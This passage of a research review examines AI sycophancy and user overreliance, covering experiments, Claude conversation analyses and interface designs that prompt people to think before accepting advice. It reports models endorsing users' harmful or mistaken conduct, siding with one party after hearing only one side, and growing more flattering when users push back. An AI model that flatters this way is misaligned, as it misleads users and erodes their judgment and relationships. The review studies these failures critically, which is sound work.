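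*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 26, 2026) is the largest study of the problem. The researchers, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts.

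Cheng and colleagues sum this up as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans", and many reports repeated the figure as a percentage increase, but it is apparently a difference in percentage points. The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the general requests, people endorsed users 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time, more than twice as often.

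Three preregistered experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Afterwards, everyone rated on 7-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after criticism.

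| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues worry that this gives companies little reason to make their models less agreeable.

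The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because every participant received either approval or criticism. The critical chatbot may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so someone who became less sure they were right may have gained a fairer view, or may have been talked into apologizing for something they hadn't done.

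In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more, but its approval changed their opinions no more than it did for participants who thought an AI had written it. This fits Ganapini and colleagues' suggestion that people would defer to a confident human adviser much as they do to a chatbot. The models differ from human advisers in how readily they approve.

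Users may not notice that they are being flattered. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who asked whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the behavior, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It never told the user they were right. Participants in the experiments often described replies as objective or fair when the replies only echoed their own views.

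Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that accompanied the *Science* study. She argues that disagreement with others is unpleasant but teaches people how to get along, and that chatbots that always approve take this feedback away. Perry had no part in the study itself, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, although The Next Web named her as a co-author.

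The Next Web also wrote that the study had found people's judgment getting worse over time, but the study could not have shown this because each participant read one reply or had one conversation. Longer use may well be worse. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to increase the longer someone talks to a model.

### How often people hand over personal decisions

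Two studies of real conversations with Claude give some idea of how common this is. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, in 2026. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 by counting each user once, and used an AI classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier found about 38,000, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

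The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or found romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because the user asked it to. People who pushed back against its first answer got sycophantic replies 18% of the time, compared with 9% for people who didn't.

These rates are much lower than those in the *Science* study, but the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted any endorsement of what the user did, often when other people had already condemned it. Anthropic used a classifier to detect failures to push back, hold a position or speak frankly in ordinary conversations. Anthropic also used its own model to evaluate its own product. It reports that in a test built from conversations that had gone wrong before, a later model,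 Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring when people hand over a decision rather than just ask for guidance. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might lead people away from their own judgment. The AI could distort their beliefs about the facts, make moral judgments for them, or take over actions that ought to express their values. In the example of the new job, the AI might give a wrong figure for the extra travel, rule on how much evenings at home should matter, or write a resignation letter that the user sends unread.

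Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. The 8% includes conversations in which Claude only failed to challenge a doubtful belief, so it is not the share of people who let Claude make their relationship decisions. It also measures potential effects, not actual ones, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next.

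In one group of conversations, users asked again and again what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. The users seemed to send these messages with little or no change, and came straight back for the next one. This is very close to surrender as Shaw and Nave define it. A few users later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 18 of every 100,000 conversations. They regard this as a minimum, since most people who regret a decision don't go back to tell the chatbot.

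Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which matches the preference for flattery in the *Science* experiments. Such conversations also became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different people may have started to leave ratings.

Under their framework, some cases of cognitive surrender are harmless. Someone who follows advice that suits their values loses nothing by it, even if they barely thought about it. But a person can be led astray even after hours of careful thought if the AI has given them false facts.

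Neither study could observe how people acted after the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes two others that examined whether people took an AI's advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted advice that was badly justified. They were evidently paying attention to the reasons, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of surrender.

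A randomized trial by Soh and colleagues, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), comes closest to Yoo's situation. Over four days, participants reflected on their careers either in conversation with GPT-4o or in an online journal. The researchers ran the trial first with students and then with a national online sample. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans than those who kept a journal. The AI may have unsettled good plans, or it may have helped people notice poor ones. A commitment questionnaire can't distinguish the two, and the one-month follow-up was too early to show how anyone's career turned out.

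## Interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer

Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "a design and education challenge" and suggest several remedies. A chatbot could show a confidence score, flag uncertainty, explain its answers, or add warnings in particular subjects. It could also let users choose how much the AI does for them. Shaw and Nave tested none of these. The only remedy they tried was incentive pay combined with feedback.

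Other researchers have tested some of these ideas, and explanations and confidence scores have often helped less than hoped. Designs that make people think before they see the AI's advice have protected them better from wrong answers, but they can also lead people to reject correct ones.

### Commit, wait or ask

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and pushes a person to think at the moment of deciding. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can make a doctor consider alternatives before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

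In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing a different one.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's advice immediately, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. In three forcing designs, people got the same advice and explanation but first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

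| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI. The three designs had similar effects. Adding the confidence score to the explanation made no reliable difference, which is discouraging for two of Shaw and Nave's suggestions.

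The forcing designs hardly changed overall accuracy. They raised it by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that fall, and the estimate is rough.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers' conclusion that people disliked the most effective designs rests mainly on a correlation. People who did well when the AI was wrong tended to report less trust in it and less desire to use it again, possibly because they had noticed its mistakes.

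Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the forcing designs mostly helped people with a high need for cognition. In that half of the participants, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, both halves improved by similar amounts at choosing correctly what to remove, from 8% to 29% in the first half and from 9% to 26% in the second. So the evidence that one group benefited more is modest.

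By this classification, the Wharton chatbot already had a forcing function, because participants saw nothing until they opened the chat window. They still followed 80% of its wrong answers in the first experiment. Making people commit to an answer first doesn't always work either. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this, but the AI still persuaded most of those who were right but unsure to change their answers.

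### How an explanation can make a wrong answer convincing

Suppose a chatbot says the spoon in the mug-and-spoon puzzle costs 20 cents, and explains that subtracting the $2 difference from the $2.20 total leaves 20 cents. The subtraction is correct, so a reader who took the same shortcut will probably feel reassured.

Many readers won't follow the steps in an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is generally competent, which would make them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong.

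An explanation can help if it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. Checking would be easier than solving if a chatbot stated both prices, 20 cents for the spoon and $2.20 for the mug.

Citing sources for an answer may work better than explaining it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself.

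But sources can give false reassurance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested an AI assistant called CORA with doctors. When the doctors had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. But when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time. Doctors who thought CORA's citations supported its advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

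### What people lose by rejecting more advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a chatbot's answers on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They then read advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and answered again.

One group got a plain answer with an explanation. A second got the same, plus a reminder to verify the information. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth got an argument that didn't state its answer, so they had to work out which option it supported. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

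| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated made people reject more advice of both kinds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in a share *e* of disagreements, the share of good decisions is

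(1 − *e*) × *right advice followed* + *e* × *wrong advice rejected*

Leaving the answer unstated gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 8 when it is right. If *e* is the AI's error rate, this helps overall when 19*e* is greater than 8(1 − *e*), or when *e* is above about 30%.

| AI wrong in | Good decisions, plain answer | Good decisions, answer left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of disagreements | 55.0% | 60.5% |
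| 30% of disagreements | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% of disagreements | 63.8% | 58.5% |

For highlighting, the break-even point is about 44%. These figures are uncertain, because the drops in following right advice could be due to chance. They also count decisions about the advice rather than right answers, and someone who rejects a wrong option may stick with another wrong one.

The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, leaving the answer unstated does more good than harm once the AI is wrong in about 4% of disagreements. The extra step could therefore be worthwhile in a hospital, even if it would be a nuisance in a quiz.

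The user's skill matters too. Suppose an AI gets 90% of two-choice questions right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A user who is right 80% of the time will disagree with it on 26 questions out of 100, and the AI will be wrong on 8 of those, or 31%. A user who is only guessing will disagree with it on 50, and the AI will be wrong on 5 of those, or 10%. The same design could slightly help the first user and harm the second.

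Only the reminder improved people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer. On the estimation questions, leaving the answer unstated made people less likely to move toward good advice at all (67%, down from 91%) and nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first answer.

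### Questions, delays and locked chatbots

Other designs ask users to examine the AI's reasoning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about what the plan assumed, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft Research.

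People who considered the plan's assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who considered changes to a step accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. The researchers concluded that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance," but this result doesn't show that asking them is better than asking no questions. Participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

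A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It gives the group that considered assumptions less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with the group that got no questions. But it ranks all four groups in the opposite order from the first analysis, and it makes flawed drafts look easier to judge than sound ones, although participants did worse on the flawed drafts. The researchers most likely swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments by accident. If so, the adjusted analysis favors the questions about assumptions.

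Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to prompt reasoning made people better at spotting flawed claims. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which three designs meant to make people think first did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work suggesting that such designs can even make automation bias worse.

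A chatbot can also stay locked until the user has done some work. *Who Thinks First?* (Mirowski, 2026) tested this design with 398 people, who completed a writing task and then looked for errors in other passages. One group could use the chatbot's writing features only after engaging with the task. For a second group, the chatbot unlocked after a similar delay whether or not they had engaged, which separates the effect of engaging from the effect of waiting. The remaining participants had an ordinary chatbot or no chatbot.

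People who had to engage first spent more time writing but less time looking for errors, so the whole session took no longer. They also had the highest accuracy for the time they spent on the passages, but they didn't necessarily catch more errors. Someone who finds six errors in four minutes is more efficient than someone who finds seven in seven minutes, but finds one fewer.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six unusual designs. Their 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each design, with ordinary ChatGPT, and without a chatbot. One design required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. Another blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and a third answered only with questions.

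All six designs made people feel more ownership of their paragraphs than ChatGPT did, but also increased their workload and frustration. People took 3.15 minutes on average to write a paragraph with ChatGPT and about twice as long with the 20-word minimum. Their later recall of their own text averaged 0.38 out of 1 after using ChatGPT and 0.78 after using the chatbot that only asked questions.

People who wrote alone had even better recall, averaging 0.88. Writing alone also gave people the strongest sense of ownership and took less time than any of the six designs. For a paragraph this short, anyone who wants to stay involved may do best to write without AI. The experiment didn't test whether the designs helped people catch an AI's mistakes.

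Some participants found ways around the rules. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Both did extra work without thinking more about the topic.

### Open disagreement and self-tests

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several AI agents should disagree openly and leave the user to decide between them. This resembles the debate in Moot, except that Moot's vote gives the user a ready-made answer. The researchers also want the agents to differ from one another rather than be copies of one model.

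Xu and colleagues have not tested their proposal on users. They recognize that extra effort could confuse people instead of making them think carefully, and suggest measuring eye movements, pupil size and brain activity to tell the two apart. A simpler first test would be to plant wrong answers, as Shaw and Nave did, and count how many people reject them. Xu and colleagues also accept that minimizing effort is sensible for low-stakes searches for information.

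*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) presents a free website that asks people about their AI use over the past two weeks in reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. The site scores most answers from 0 to 4, averages them within each area and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. For example, an average of 2.4 becomes 60, which the site calls a "moderate" sign of offloading. The site also includes two short exercises, in which people find the flaw in a research claim and think of uses for a common object.

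Alam presents no evidence that the scores are reliable or measure what they are meant to, and says they are not a diagnosis. Most of the questions depend on people noticing their own habits. If Nave is right that people who surrender don't realize they have handed over a decision, those most affected may get reassuringly low scores.

### Who would choose a slower chatbot?

The extra time these interfaces take can easily outweigh their benefit. In the meal experiment, waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 meals would add 50 minutes. Together, the forcing designs raised correct choices from 56 to 57 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

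Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep people from learning to ignore them. But the system would have to predict when its advice is likely to be wrong, and it would be least likely to flag the mistakes it makes with the most confidence.

Companies also have little commercial reason to make a product slower, because a user who finds one chatbot tiresome can switch to another. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found the advice less helpful with each of the three changes. As with sycophancy, people may prefer a version that serves them less well.

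Education is an exception, because students and teachers may want the effort. OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), it takes students through problems step by step instead of just giving the answer. Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning Mode (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*).

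OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that students with one of two versions of study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a control group. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* reports that only the microeconomics students gained. OpenAI said it was still analyzing the data.

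The control group used ordinary online resources and no AI, so the study can't separate the effect of study mode's questions from the effect of having AI at all. A third group using ordinary ChatGPT would have made that possible.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested training instead of an interface. Researchers at Bocconi University, working with OpenAI, studied more than 1,000 students, giving some access to ChatGPT and some an exercise in causal reasoning. ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of the students' work, and the exercise had a separate, complementary benefit.

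No large AI company appears to have published a test of whether a feature in its chatbot helps users reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones. A company could run one by giving the feature to a random half of its volunteers and asking everyone questions with known answers, including some questions the chatbot gets wrong.
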